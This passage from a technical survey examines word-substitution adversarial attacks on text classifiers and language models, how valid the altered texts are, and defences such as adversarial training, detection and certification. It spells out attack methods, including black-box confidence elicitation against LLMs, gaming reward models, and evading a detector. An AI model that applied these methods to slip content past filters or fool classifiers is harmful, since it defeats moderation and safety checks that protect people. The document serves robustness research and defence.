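Under strict rules, TFAdjusted still flips 10.6% of the MR sentences, and its altered sentences have an average meaning rating above 4. But Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often just changes the form of a verb. High similarity thresholds favour such changes, because another form of the same word tends to lie closer in the vector space than a true synonym does.

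LanguageTool misses most errors in verb form. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News sentences in which it had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. So although TFAdjusted adds no grammatical errors that LanguageTool can detect, it may add others.

If changing "recommend" to "recommends" flips a classifier's decision, the classifier has still made a mistake, since every reader would understand the sentence. The altered text meets the standards for meaning and label but not for grammar. Such flips show a real weakness in the classifier, but they don't show that it misclassifies correct English.

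Strict filters also discard some good attacks. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some substitutions that scored below TFAdjusted's thresholds. A better search also finds more flips under the same rules. When Morris and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search, TFAdjusted's success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 12.0%. The true share of texts with a valid flip could therefore be higher or lower than TFAdjusted's figures.

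### Does an attacker need good grammar?

What an altered text must preserve depends on who reads it. In an example from Morris and colleagues, people who download an illegally shared document know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can still understand it. A plagiarist needs grammatical text, and a phishing email has to look genuine to its victim. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news must keep its false message and look as if a person wrote it.

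An attacker can therefore accept clumsy wording, but readers must usually still understand the message. Getting hateful comments past a filter gains the attacker nothing if no reader recognises them as hateful any more. The argument that clumsy wording is acceptable therefore supports TextFooler, whose texts mostly keep their label, more than it supports BAE.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that bad grammar did not make people suspicious. By their count, participants suspected only 44.6% of the texts with grammatical errors but 73.0% of those without. The analysis may have reversed the answers, because the questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If so, the finding would be reversed too, and bad grammar would be a warning sign. This would also explain why people reported fewer errors in texts with more changes while LanguageTool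 found more.

### Are fluent replacements better?

A fluent replacement can still change the meaning. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack combines beam search with replacements from RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, and can also delete words. On a fact-checking task, it flipped practically every decision, including those of a classifier trained on altered texts. The altered texts scored between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how close their meaning was to the originals.

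Human evaluators in a research competition disagreed with that score, judging that 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute many of the changed meanings to the language model, which may propose an antonym, and suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. Meaning is also especially hard to preserve in claims for fact-checking, because changing a single name or number can make a true statement false.

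An attacker can instead ask a large language model for synonyms. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and GPT-4 rated texts made this way well above those of earlier attacks. This method is more promising than filling a gap in the sentence, because the attacker explicitly asks for words with the same meaning. But the texts from earlier attacks were poor, so a clear improvement doesn't establish that most of the new ones are valid.

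Tuning an attack to protect the meaning can also help. *PromptRobust* (2023) did this for each of its attacks. Five volunteers then compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and accepted at least 85% as having the same meaning. These prompts were instructions to language models, not reviews or claims to classify. Loose wording may matter less in an instruction than in a sentence whose classification depends on one adjective.

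### Language models as judges

Attacks on large language models still have to preserve the text's meaning, as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) requires. Checking thousands of texts by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use another language model to do it.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text against 36 kinds of attack, including some that rewrite more than single words. GPT-4o's average ratings for preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, depending on the attack. Three people then checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

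Staying on topic is an easier requirement than keeping the meaning, since "the drug works" and "the drug fails" share a topic. The difference may matter little here, because the task is to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and a change of meaning need not change the correct answer.

Tran used only a model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the altered texts kept their meaning. It judged 313 pairs of original and altered texts, three times each. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, to check that the model wasn't simply accepting near-identical texts, and found that it accepted many rewrites with large changes in wording. This check would not reveal cases where the model missed one small word that reverses the meaning, which a word substitution attack may exploit.

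A better safeguard is to compare the model's judgments with people's on the same texts. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), ChatGPT and three English teachers answered the same questions about the fluency and meaning of 300 pairs from TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) returned to human judges because automatic similarity scores had matched human opinions poorly. The annotators saw two altered versions of each text, produced by different attacks and shown in random order, and chose which was more natural and which better preserved the meaning.

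### What invalid texts do to the comparison with random edits

A guided attack picks the substitutions that lower the classifier's score most, and substitutions that distort the meaning often lower it. Suppose ten candidates for a word pass the filters, and the two that change the meaning also lower the score most. A random draw picks one of those two 20% of the time, but an attack that tests all ten always does. After three such substitutions, 49% of the randomly altered texts and all of the guided attack's texts contain at least one distortion, so the two sets are not equally valid even though both methods used the same filters.

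*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that a successful attack may expose a failure of the similarity constraint rather than of the classifier. The search tries many candidates, so it has many chances to find one that the constraint wrongly accepts.

Hauser and colleagues found signs of this selection. The attacks they studied tended to use words with low similarity to the originals. In AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement only 18 times. PWWS also tended to choose words typical of a wrong class. Of the original words, 60% had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with only 16% of the replacements. Picking one of the four classes at random would give 25%.

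But these figures compare the replacements with the original words, not with random draws from the same candidates. A thesaurus lists many rare words, so random synonyms would also be rarer than the words they replace. With TextFooler, 24.6% of replacements were most typical of the correct class, almost exactly the 25% expected by chance. The search probably favours words that distort the meaning, but these data aren't enough to measure how strongly.

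How much of the gap between ranked and random positions remains depends on how strictly we judge whether the meaning was preserved. TextFooler flipped 87% of BERT's correct decisions on MR with ranked positions and 21% with random ones. If the text kept its label in only 86% of the ranked flips, as the survey suggests, those flips would still make up 75% of the decisions, more than three times the random figure even if every random flip was valid. If only 4% of the ranked flips were valid, as Hauser and colleagues estimate for their own test sets, the ranked figure would fall to 3.5%. The random figure would also fall, because the random version chose its replacements in the same way, but nobody has measured by how much. These calculations are rough because the percentages come from different models and texts.

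A random word drawn from the whole vocabulary will usually damage a sentence more than a synonym does, so comparing a guided attack with such substitutions could make the attack's advantage look too small. A fair control would change the same number of words and draw the replacements at random from the same filtered candidates. Running this control once at the attack's positions and once at random positions would separate the effect of choosing positions from the effect of choosing replacements. Neither version should query the classifier before the final text is ready.

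Readers would then label the flipped texts from both methods, mixed with unaltered ones, without knowing which was which. Their labels for the unaltered texts would show how often they disagree with the official label anyway. The comparison between methods would use the share of all attacked texts that flip the classifier's decision while readers still give them the original label. Berger and colleagues used the same filters for their random trials as for their greedy search, but they counted flips as successes without asking readers whether the original label still held.

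## What protects a classifier against a few chosen substitutions?

Training on altered texts protects a classifier best when the training program keeps making new ones as the classifier changes. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) reports that this method raised BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB reviews from 41.2% to 78.9%. But a classifier that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Only a certificate rules this out, because it proves that no allowed change of up to a stated number of words can flip the decision. Recent work reports certificates for an average of about 1.6 to 3.5 words per text. Classifiers built for certification are often less accurate on ordinary text.

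### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with the labels of the originals. If a classifier labels the invented review negative when its ending is changed to "genuinely wondrous", adversarial training adds that version with the label "positive", so the classifier learns to treat the two wordings alike.

In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets and kept the altered texts that fooled BERT. They retrained BERT on these texts and the originals, then attacked the new model.

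| Test set | After-attack accuracy, normal training | After-attack accuracy, adversarial training | Words changed, normal | Words changed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 21.0% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 20.1% |

In a 20-word MR sentence, TextFooler now changed about four words instead of three. On SNLI it still changed only one or two. The new model's decisions were slightly harder to flip, but the attack still flipped most of them.

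One likely reason is that the added texts exploited weaknesses of the old model. Retraining gives a model new weaknesses, and the next attack searches for those. A training program can address this by attacking the current model at every step. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half the texts in each step are originals and half are altered versions the attack has just found. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) compared the two approaches on AG News. Texts made during training gave more robustness than texts made in advance against all four attacks tested.

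Ivgi and Berant used a stricter search space than TextFooler's. An attack could replace at most 10% of the words, and each synonym had to pass automatic checks that it kept the part of speech, fit the sentence and preserved its meaning. Graduate students correctly labelled 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 98% of the originals, so most flips in this space are real errors by the classifier.

They attacked each text with TextFooler and with their own method, BFF, a best-first search that can return to an earlier version of the text when a promising series of changes fails. Each attack could query the classifier up to 2,000 times, and the classifier passed only if it withstood both. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB.

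| Altered texts used in training | After-attack accuracy | Training time (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 |
| 1 random version of each text | 50.3% | 1.5 |
| 8 random versions of each text | 60.9% | 8 |
| TextFooler versions made in advance | 49.0% | 56 |
| BFF versions made in advance | 54.3% | 60 |
| TextFooler versions made at each step | 67.4% | 58 |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, at each step | 68.5% | 249 |
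| BFF versions made at each step | 78.9% | 271 |

With TextFooler, making the altered texts at each step took about as long as making them in advance and added 18 percentage points. The best result required 271 times the normal training time. None of these methods lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews; it stayed between 93.4% and 94.2%.

On SST-2, the best method raised after-attack accuracy only from 80.5% to 85.3%. Accuracy had less room for improvement because an average SST-2 text in this experiment had fewer than three replaceable words and about 28 altered versions. On a set of yes/no questions about encyclopedia passages, after-attack accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.7%.

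In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), repeated rounds of adversarial training gradually lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB text. The attack succeeded less and less often, and the share of words it had to replace rose at first, then fell. The paper attributes the fall to the model first learning to resist attacks that needed many replacements, which left only those that needed few. The average share of words replaced can therefore fall even as a model becomes more robust.

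### Random or chosen edits for training?

Random edits are surprisingly useful for training. In Ivgi and Berant's results, adding one random version of each review helped about as much as adding one TextFooler version made in advance (50.3% against 49.0%), and the random version needed no queries to the model. A BFF version helped somewhat more. Eight random versions helped more than either the TextFooler or the BFF version, in about a seventh of the training time.

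Training on random substitutions can help even though they seldom flip a decision. A random synonym can still shift the score, and training on it with the original label teaches the classifier to reduce such shifts, including those far too small to cause a flip. An attack adds up shifts in one direction, so it is less likely to succeed if they all shrink. Ivgi and Berant didn't test this explanation, but it fits the result that more random versions generally helped more, up to about eight on IMDB.

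Chosen edits are better than random ones at finding the largest shifts, but only for the model the attack has just examined, so their advantage is greatest when the program regenerates them at every step. Picking the worst of 1,000 random versions is also a guided method, so its 68.5% doesn't measure what unguided edits can do.

Training on altered texts can also teach a classifier to make mistakes. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler's search space allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling" in a favourable review. Adding that version to the training data as a positive review would teach the classifier to ignore a word that should count against the film. Random synonyms carry the same risk, though probably less of it.

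Hauser and colleagues also found that training on data similar to the attacks prevents many flips. Adding a post-processing step brought the success rates of the attacks they studied below 5%. They see this as further evidence that the attacks succeed mainly by giving the model poor text. If so, the defence mostly trains BERT to handle bad synonyms, which is useful against a real attacker, but we learn less from it about how BERT handles good ones.

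### Attacks that the training did not include

Robustness carries over fairly well to a new search method that draws on the same synonyms. Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on BFF texts generated at each training step, then attacked it with a genetic algorithm not used in training. After-attack accuracy on IMDB was 81.9%, compared with 54.1% for the normally trained model. Training on TextFooler texts made in advance helped mainly against TextFooler itself, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 77.5%. Against BFF, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 52.5%, and against an attack that samples random versions and keeps the one most harmful to the classifier, it fell from 73.1% to 67.7%.

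Attacks with other sources of replacements are harder to resist. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) trained five language models to classify the sentiment of Bangla texts and added altered texts to the training data. With the most varied mix of altered texts, TextFooler still flipped 30.9% of the correct decisions and BAE flipped 51.7%. With only paraphrases, they flipped 33.5% and 56.2%, so the wider mix helped little. The choice of model mattered more. Averaged over the training mixes, BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against the most robust model and 64.2% against the least robust.

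Ahmed and colleagues didn't run the same tests on these models without adversarial training, so the size of its benefit is unknown. Some of the remaining flips may also be correct, since BAE often changes a text's meaning in English and nobody checked the altered Bangla texts by hand.

A defence can also fail when the attacker switches to a different kind of edit. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on messages with inserted letters and messages with invisible characters. They then tested it on other edits, against a filter trained on all of them. The partly trained filter trailed by at most 2.3 percentage points on five edits that change visible letters, spaces or parts of words. On homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters, it trailed by 19.8 points, catching 79.7% of the spam compared with 99.5%.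 The partial training still helped, since the original BERT filter had caught 41.3%.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied adversarial training to models that score texts instead of classifying them. Some of these models rank passages for a search query. Others, called reward models, rate a language model's answers so that it can learn from the ratings. An attack on a reward model edits the worse of two answers until it scores higher than the better one. The edits can change the answer's meaning.

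One defense combined training on simple edits to letters and words, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text, and small shifts of the word vectors. The table shows its effect on reward models.

| Attack | Success, normal training | Success, combined training | Average edits, normal | Average edits, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
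| Swaps from a masked language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The attacks could make up to 512 edits, far more than any attack on a classifier described so far. Tamber and colleagues chose this limit because a lower one can make a model look more robust than it is. With a limit of 60 edits, the combined training might have appeared to stop many of the masked-model attacks, when it mostly increased the number of edits they needed.

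Training on one type of swap usually helped against other types too, but not reliably against inserted text. For one kind of ranking model, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time with normal training and 21.8% after training on gradient-guided swaps. Training on inserted text cut the rate to 0.2%.

In the same study, Tamber and colleagues also used the robust reward models to train versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Another language model compared these versions' answers with those of versions trained on ordinary reward models. Answers from the versions trained on robust reward models were rated better in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. The comparison measured the quality of the answers, not how easily substituted words could flip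 a decision.

### Spotting altered texts

A defender can try to reject altered texts before acting on the label, instead of making the classifier more robust. *RTD-Guard* does this with ELECTRA, an existing language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced.

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token how likely it is that someone replaced it.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
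3. It queries the classifier with the text before and after masking.
4. If the confidence in the first label changes by more than a set amount, it reports the text as altered.

In one news item, an attack had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which stands out in context. Masking such words often removes the attack's effect. When an attack had caused a sports story to be classified as science and technology, masking restored the correct label with 98% confidence. The decision on an unaltered text usually doesn't depend so heavily on a few odd words, so masking the five oddest changes little. The detector thus uses the difference between random and chosen changes to identify altered texts.

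RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News, 98.5% on IMDB and 99.1% on Yelp, with the threshold set so that it flagged 10% of normal texts by mistake. It caught 96.3% to 100% of the texts from TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler. At this threshold, if only one text in 100 were altered, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false, so a service with few attacks would need a much stricter threshold.

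The test also used a fixed set of altered texts, made to fool only BERT. An attacker who knew about the detector could run it on every candidate and keep only substitutions that pass. This would add a constraint to the search, and the paper doesn't measure how often the search would still succeed.

### Bounds that cover every synonym

Testing a defence with attacks can only show that those attacks failed. A certificate for d words proves that flipping the decision takes at least d + 1 substitutions. Checking every altered text is impractical, so certification methods use a proof that covers all of them at once.

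Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied one such method, interval bound propagation, to word substitutions in 2019. In outline, it works like this.

1. List the permitted synonyms for each word and look up their vectors.
2. For each coordinate, note the lowest and highest value among these vectors. The resulting intervals form a box that contains the word and all its synonyms.
3. Pass the boxes through the network. At each layer, calculate the lowest and highest value that every number could take.
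4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no combination of the listed synonyms can flip the decision.

This certificate covers changes to every word in the text at once, but the boxes also contain many points that don't represent any permitted word. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). The box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which belong to neither word. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, the true result is always 1, but the method only bounds it between 0 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Ivgi and Berant note that the bounds become too loose to be practical for transformers.

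To get useful certificates, developers train the network to keep its bounds tight, which lowers its accuracy. In *S-GBT*'s comparison, a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 89.7% to 81.7%, and an LSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. But under three attacks on IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy was about 76%, compared with less than 3% after normal training. The certificate, however, holds only for the listed synonyms, and a defender seldom knows which list an attacker will use.

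*S-GBT* limits how fast the network's outputs can change. Let M_ij be the greatest possible slope of output i with respect to input number j, and let T_ijk limit how fast that slope changes as input k varies. If an attack changes each input number x_j by δ_j, then output F_i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The training penalises large values of M and T. Since M already limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is a valid bound without the second. For example, if the slope is at most 0.5 and the input changes by 1, the output can move by at most 0.5. If T is 0.2, the full formula gives 0.6, which is a weaker guarantee. Limiting T may still help by making the network smoother during training, but it doesn't tighten this bound.

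The paper reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. This is the share of texts labelled correctly before a particular attack that withstood it, not the share proven robust, and the paper gives no certified number of words. The convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered Yahoo questions fell from 72.6% to 63.3%, so if 88.6% of the correct decisions withstand the PWWS attack, only about 56% of all questions remain correct.

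This affects the comparison with earlier defences. Accuracy under attack can exceed ordinary accuracy only if it is measured on correctly classified texts alone. It is higher in most of *S-GBT*'s own results but in none of the results the paper lists for other defences. If the other defences' results count all texts, the 56% should be compared with 66.2% for the best earlier method, and the reported advantage on this task disappears. The LSTM's ordinary accuracy on IMDB fell much less, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

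### A vote over masked copies

Another kind of certificate treats the classifier as a black box and uses random masking. The method was first used on images, and RanMASK applied it to text in 2021. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in a more general form. The basic version has four steps.

1. Take a text of n words and make copies in which only k words are visible and a mask replaces each of the others. There are C(n, k) such copies. A base classifier labels every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the decision. Let p be the winning class's share of the votes.
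2. Now suppose an attacker changes d words. Pair each copy of the original with the copy of the altered text that has the same positions visible. If all the changed words are hidden, the two copies are identical and get the same vote.
3. To hide all d changed words, the k visible words must come from the other n − d. This is true of C(n − d, k) copies. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).
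4. In the worst case, all these copies voted for the winning class before and vote for a rival afterwards. The winning class then keeps a share of p − Δ. If p − Δ is above one half, it still wins, whichever d words the attacker changed and whatever they put in their place.

If a text has 100 words and each copy leaves ten visible, the probability that a copy hides one particular word is 90/100. For two particular words it is (90/100) × (89/99), for three it is (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98), and so on.

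| Words changed | Copies that show a changed word | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | above 60.00% |
| 2 | 19.09% | above 69.09% |
| 3 | 27.35% | above 77.35% |
| 4 | 34.84% | above 84.84% |
| 5 | 41.62% | above 91.62% |
| 6 | 47.77% | above 97.77% |
| 7 | 53.33% | impossible |

With seven changes, more than half of the copies show a changed word, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

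With more than two classes, the majority rule is stricter than necessary. The decision is safe if the winner's share minus Δ stays above each rival's share plus Δ. Suppose a news item gets 70% of its votes for sports and 10% for each of the other topics. After three changes, sports keeps at least 42.65% and no other topic can have more than 37.35%, so the decision is safe even though 70% is below the 77.35% in the table.

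The guarantee covers the worst possible choice of words, even though the defender measures only how stable the labels are under random masking. Each word is visible in only 10% of the masked copies, so it can affect at most 10% of the votes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses the most influential words, because the proof assumes that every copy showing one of them changes its vote. Random substitutions gave no such assurance in the earlier experiments, because BERT received the whole text and a single word could move the score past the margin.

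The guarantee applies only to the vote. If the base classifier reads the complete text, one chosen word may still flip its decision.

Voting without the masking does not protect a classifier either. Salman and colleagues combined seven spam filters of different designs by majority vote. On spam with homoglyphs, the vote caught only 17.6% of the messages, although BERT, one of the seven, caught 41.3% alone. All seven filters received the same altered characters, and most missed the same messages. Flagging a message when even a minority of the filters classified it as spam caught 85.0% but also increased false alarms.

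### The price of hiding words

Showing fewer words in each copy gives a stronger guarantee. For a 100-word text, the method can certify up to 12 changes, rather than 6, if each copy shows only five words. With 20 visible words, it can certify up to 3. With 50, it can't certify any, because each word appears in half of the copies.

Longer texts don't raise the limit by themselves. If 10% of the words are visible, the chance that all d changed words are hidden is roughly 0.9^d, so the limit is still six changes for a 1,000-word text. A long text can still be easier to certify, because showing only 5% of 1,000 words leaves 50 visible, which may be plenty to judge its class.

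Masking does the most harm when the decision depends on a few words. In the invented 100-word review used to explain why chosen words work, five strong words contributed +2 each and the other 95 contributed −5 in total. If the −5 is spread evenly and masked words contribute nothing, a copy with ten visible words is positive when it shows at least one strong word and negative otherwise. But 58% of the copies show none of the five, so the vote classifies the review as negative, although the complete text scored +5 and was positive. Training the base classifier on masked texts could reduce this problem, but the classifier still couldn't use the strong words in copies that mask them.

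A 100-word text also has about 17 trillion copies with ten visible words, far too many to label, so the defender labels a random sample and estimates the share that gets each label. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 copies and a 95% confidence level. If the classifier labels 790 of them "positive", the observed share of 79% is above the 77.35% needed to certify three changes. But the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 76%, so the method certifies only two. The guarantee has a small chance of error, and each text requires 1,000 queries instead of one.

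### Certified sizes and what attacks achieve

CluCERT modifies the vote to certify predictions against more word changes. A language model first removes the less important words from the text. The method then fills the masked positions with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. The table shows the average number of changes that Wang and colleagues report as certified, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

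| Test set | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |

All three methods worked on the shortened texts. The certified sizes varied a lot between texts, and on SST-2 their standard deviation was as large as their average.

CluCERT's additions weaken the proof. The certified number applies to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text, which may affect which words are kept. The proof also requires that two copies be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. They may not be if the method looks up a synonym for each hidden word, because an altered word can have different synonyms. An attacker might also influence which copies are in the largest group.

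Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor γ, the greatest probability that a copy changes its vote when it shows a changed word. They set γ equal to the winning vote share instead of calculating it, which assumes that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of its original vote. In the 100-word example, a vote share of 90% certifies four changes without the factor. With γ = 0.9, five changes lower the share by only 0.9 × 41.62%, or 37.46 percentage points, so the method certifies five. Because CluCERT's figures depend on the independence assumption, they are better read as estimates than as proven limits.

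It is hard to judge how much CluCERT lowers accuracy, because the paper reports no results without a defence. In separate tests with Vicuna, an open language model, CluCERT classified 91.0% of SST-2 and 84.3% of AG News correctly. RanMASK, which leaves the masks in place, reached 84.2% and 82.3%. TextBugger flipped 41.3% of CluCERT's decisions on SST-2 and 29.8% on AG News. This doesn't contradict the certificates, since the attack could change more words than they cover and the tests used a different base model.

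Against BERT without a defence, TextFooler changed about nine of the 43 words in an AG News item, and the best attack on SST-2 changed about two of 17. TextFooler's nine words are the count for one attack limited to approximate synonyms, and a better search would need fewer. A masking certificate is meant to cover every search and every replacement word, so a certificate for only 3.51 words isn't worse than no defence. The single-word attack by Xu and colleagues is a closer comparison because it didn't require synonyms. It flipped 82.7% of BERT's correct decisions on AG News with one word.

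For short texts, a certificate that allows any replacement word also can't cover many substitutions without causing errors. Changing "perfect" to "dull" in "a perfect performance" should change the label, so a classifier certified against any one-word change to that review would have to mislabel one of the two versions. Interval bounds avoid this problem by allowing only listed synonyms, but the certificate's usefulness then depends on the quality of the list.

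## Are large language models harder to flip?

Large language models are not reliably harder to flip than BERT, and how a model learned the task seems to matter more than its size. In *PivotAttack*, 100 queries per text flipped 9.7% of BERT's decisions on Yelp reviews. The same number of queries flipped 3.9% of decisions by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the task, and 16.1% when the same model had only a written instruction. The most capable general model in the experiments below is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell from them how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

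### Classifying with a prompt

An operator can turn a general language model into a classifier by giving it a prompt that combines an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", with the text to classify. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and a program reads the label from it. The operator can instead compute the probability of each possible label and pick the most probable one, which gives a score like an ordinary classifier's. Companies that sell access to a model often return only the generated text, so an attacker sees a label without a score.

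Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get around this by prompting the model for several guesses and a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". Their attack combines these into one score per class. It then goes through up to five words in random order, tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and keeps those that lower the score of the current class.

In one example, a review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama 3's answers give it a score of 0.13 for negative sentiment. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raises that score to 0.33. Replacing "look" with "heed" raises it to 0.78 and flips the decision.

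The attack can work even when the model's stated confidence is inaccurate. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, Llama 3's confidence was a weak guide to the correct answer, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack still flipped more decisions there than on reviews or news.

### Measuring the noise floor

A language model usually draws each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, but a commercial service may still give different answers to identical requests. The noise floor is the rate at which answers change when the text hasn't changed.

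Even a low rate of random errors can produce many false successes when an attack tries many edits. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to an unedited text 1% of the time. If an attack sends 100 edited versions and none of the edits has any effect, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would count that wrong answer as a flip.

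Sending the final text three more times and requiring at least two wrong answers reduces the chance of a false success to 0.03% in this example. The check is weaker for texts near the decision boundary. If the model gets an unedited text wrong 30% of the time, it will give at least two wrong answers out of three 22% of the time. The experimenter therefore also has to rerun the original texts and leave out the unstable ones.

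*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure for Jev, a model that answers questions about a text by choosing from fixed options. The study attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly twice. When these questions were sent again unedited, 4 of 2,388 answers were wrong, a noise floor of 0.17%. That figure applies to an unusually stable set of questions. For 586 of the benchmark's 862 questions, the reference answer is an answer that Jev itself had given consistently in ten runs.

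Formento and colleagues report no noise floor, and some of their results show why one would help. Their attack flipped 38.3% of the AG News decisions of Mistral, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, when the temperature was near zero, and 78.4% when it was 0.7. Chance errors on the original texts probably don't explain most of the rise, since up to twenty unguided rewordings per text flipped only 1.8% of decisions at the higher temperature. But a guided attack pushes a text towards the decision boundary, where the label can change from run to run, and stops at the first wrong label, so it may count chance errors as flips. Rerunning the altered texts would show how many flips were stable.

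GPT-4o's answers may also have varied between runs. Before the attacks, it answered 64%, 65% and 68% of the StrategyQA questions correctly in three runs of about 100 questions each. If the questions were the same each time, at least four answers changed without any edit to the questions.

### Word substitutions when scores are visible

Belde and colleagues attacked two encoders (the family that includes BERT) and four models they class as large language models. The table shows their results for ordinary word-by-word ranking with WordNet synonyms. The query counts include only successful attacks.

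| Model | Flipped, IMDB | Words changed | Queries | Flipped, AG News | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (encoder) | 99% | 7% | 425 | 73% | 26% | 153 |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 70% | 7% | 303 | 78% | 28% | 154 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 12% | 593 | 72% | 27% | 156 |
| GPT-Neo | 98% | 8% | 462 | 71% | 26% | 153 |
| T5 | 99% | 8% | 412 | 67% | 29% | 171 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 7% | 430 | 67% | 28% | 155 |

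Llama 3 was about as easy to flip as DistilBERT on IMDB and slightly harder on AG News. The hardest model to flip on IMDB was DeBERTa, an encoder. On single sentences from film reviews, the hardest was DistilBERT, also an encoder, with a flip rate of 78%, compared with 95% for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These figures, from Belde and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that encoders are the easiest to attack.

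The Llama 3 in the table classified 96% of the AG News items correctly before the attack. Formento and colleagues' version, which was given the task in a prompt, classified only 62% correctly. The model in the table had therefore probably learned the task from labelled examples.

These flips took many words, about 15 in an average IMDB review and 12 in a news item, because the attack had no limit on how many it could change. For DistilBERT on IMDB, Belde and colleagues also tried limiting the number of changes. The attack flipped 18% of the decisions with at most three changes, 27% with five and 56% with fifteen. They didn't set these limits for Llama 3 or run a random control on any model, so the table doesn't show how much Llama 3's flips depended on the choice of words.

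### The same model with and without training

*PivotAttack* gives a more direct comparison because it attacks the same Qwen2.5 model both ways. The attack uses only the labels the model returns and at most 100 queries per text. It changes very few words (5% to 6% on MR, or about one per sentence). The table shows the share of decisions it flipped.

| Model | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo! Answers |
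|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 9.7% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 30.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | 3.9% | 6.5% | 32.1% | 29.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt only | 16.1% | 21.8% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3, prompt only | 39.8% | 34.9% | 62.2% | 54.6% | 88.7% |

Training on the task lowered Qwen's flip rate on all five test sets, and by a factor of three to four on Yelp and Amazon. The training probably widens the margin on typical texts, so substituting a single word is less likely to move a text across the decision boundary. Without this training, Qwen flipped more often than BERT on every set except MR.

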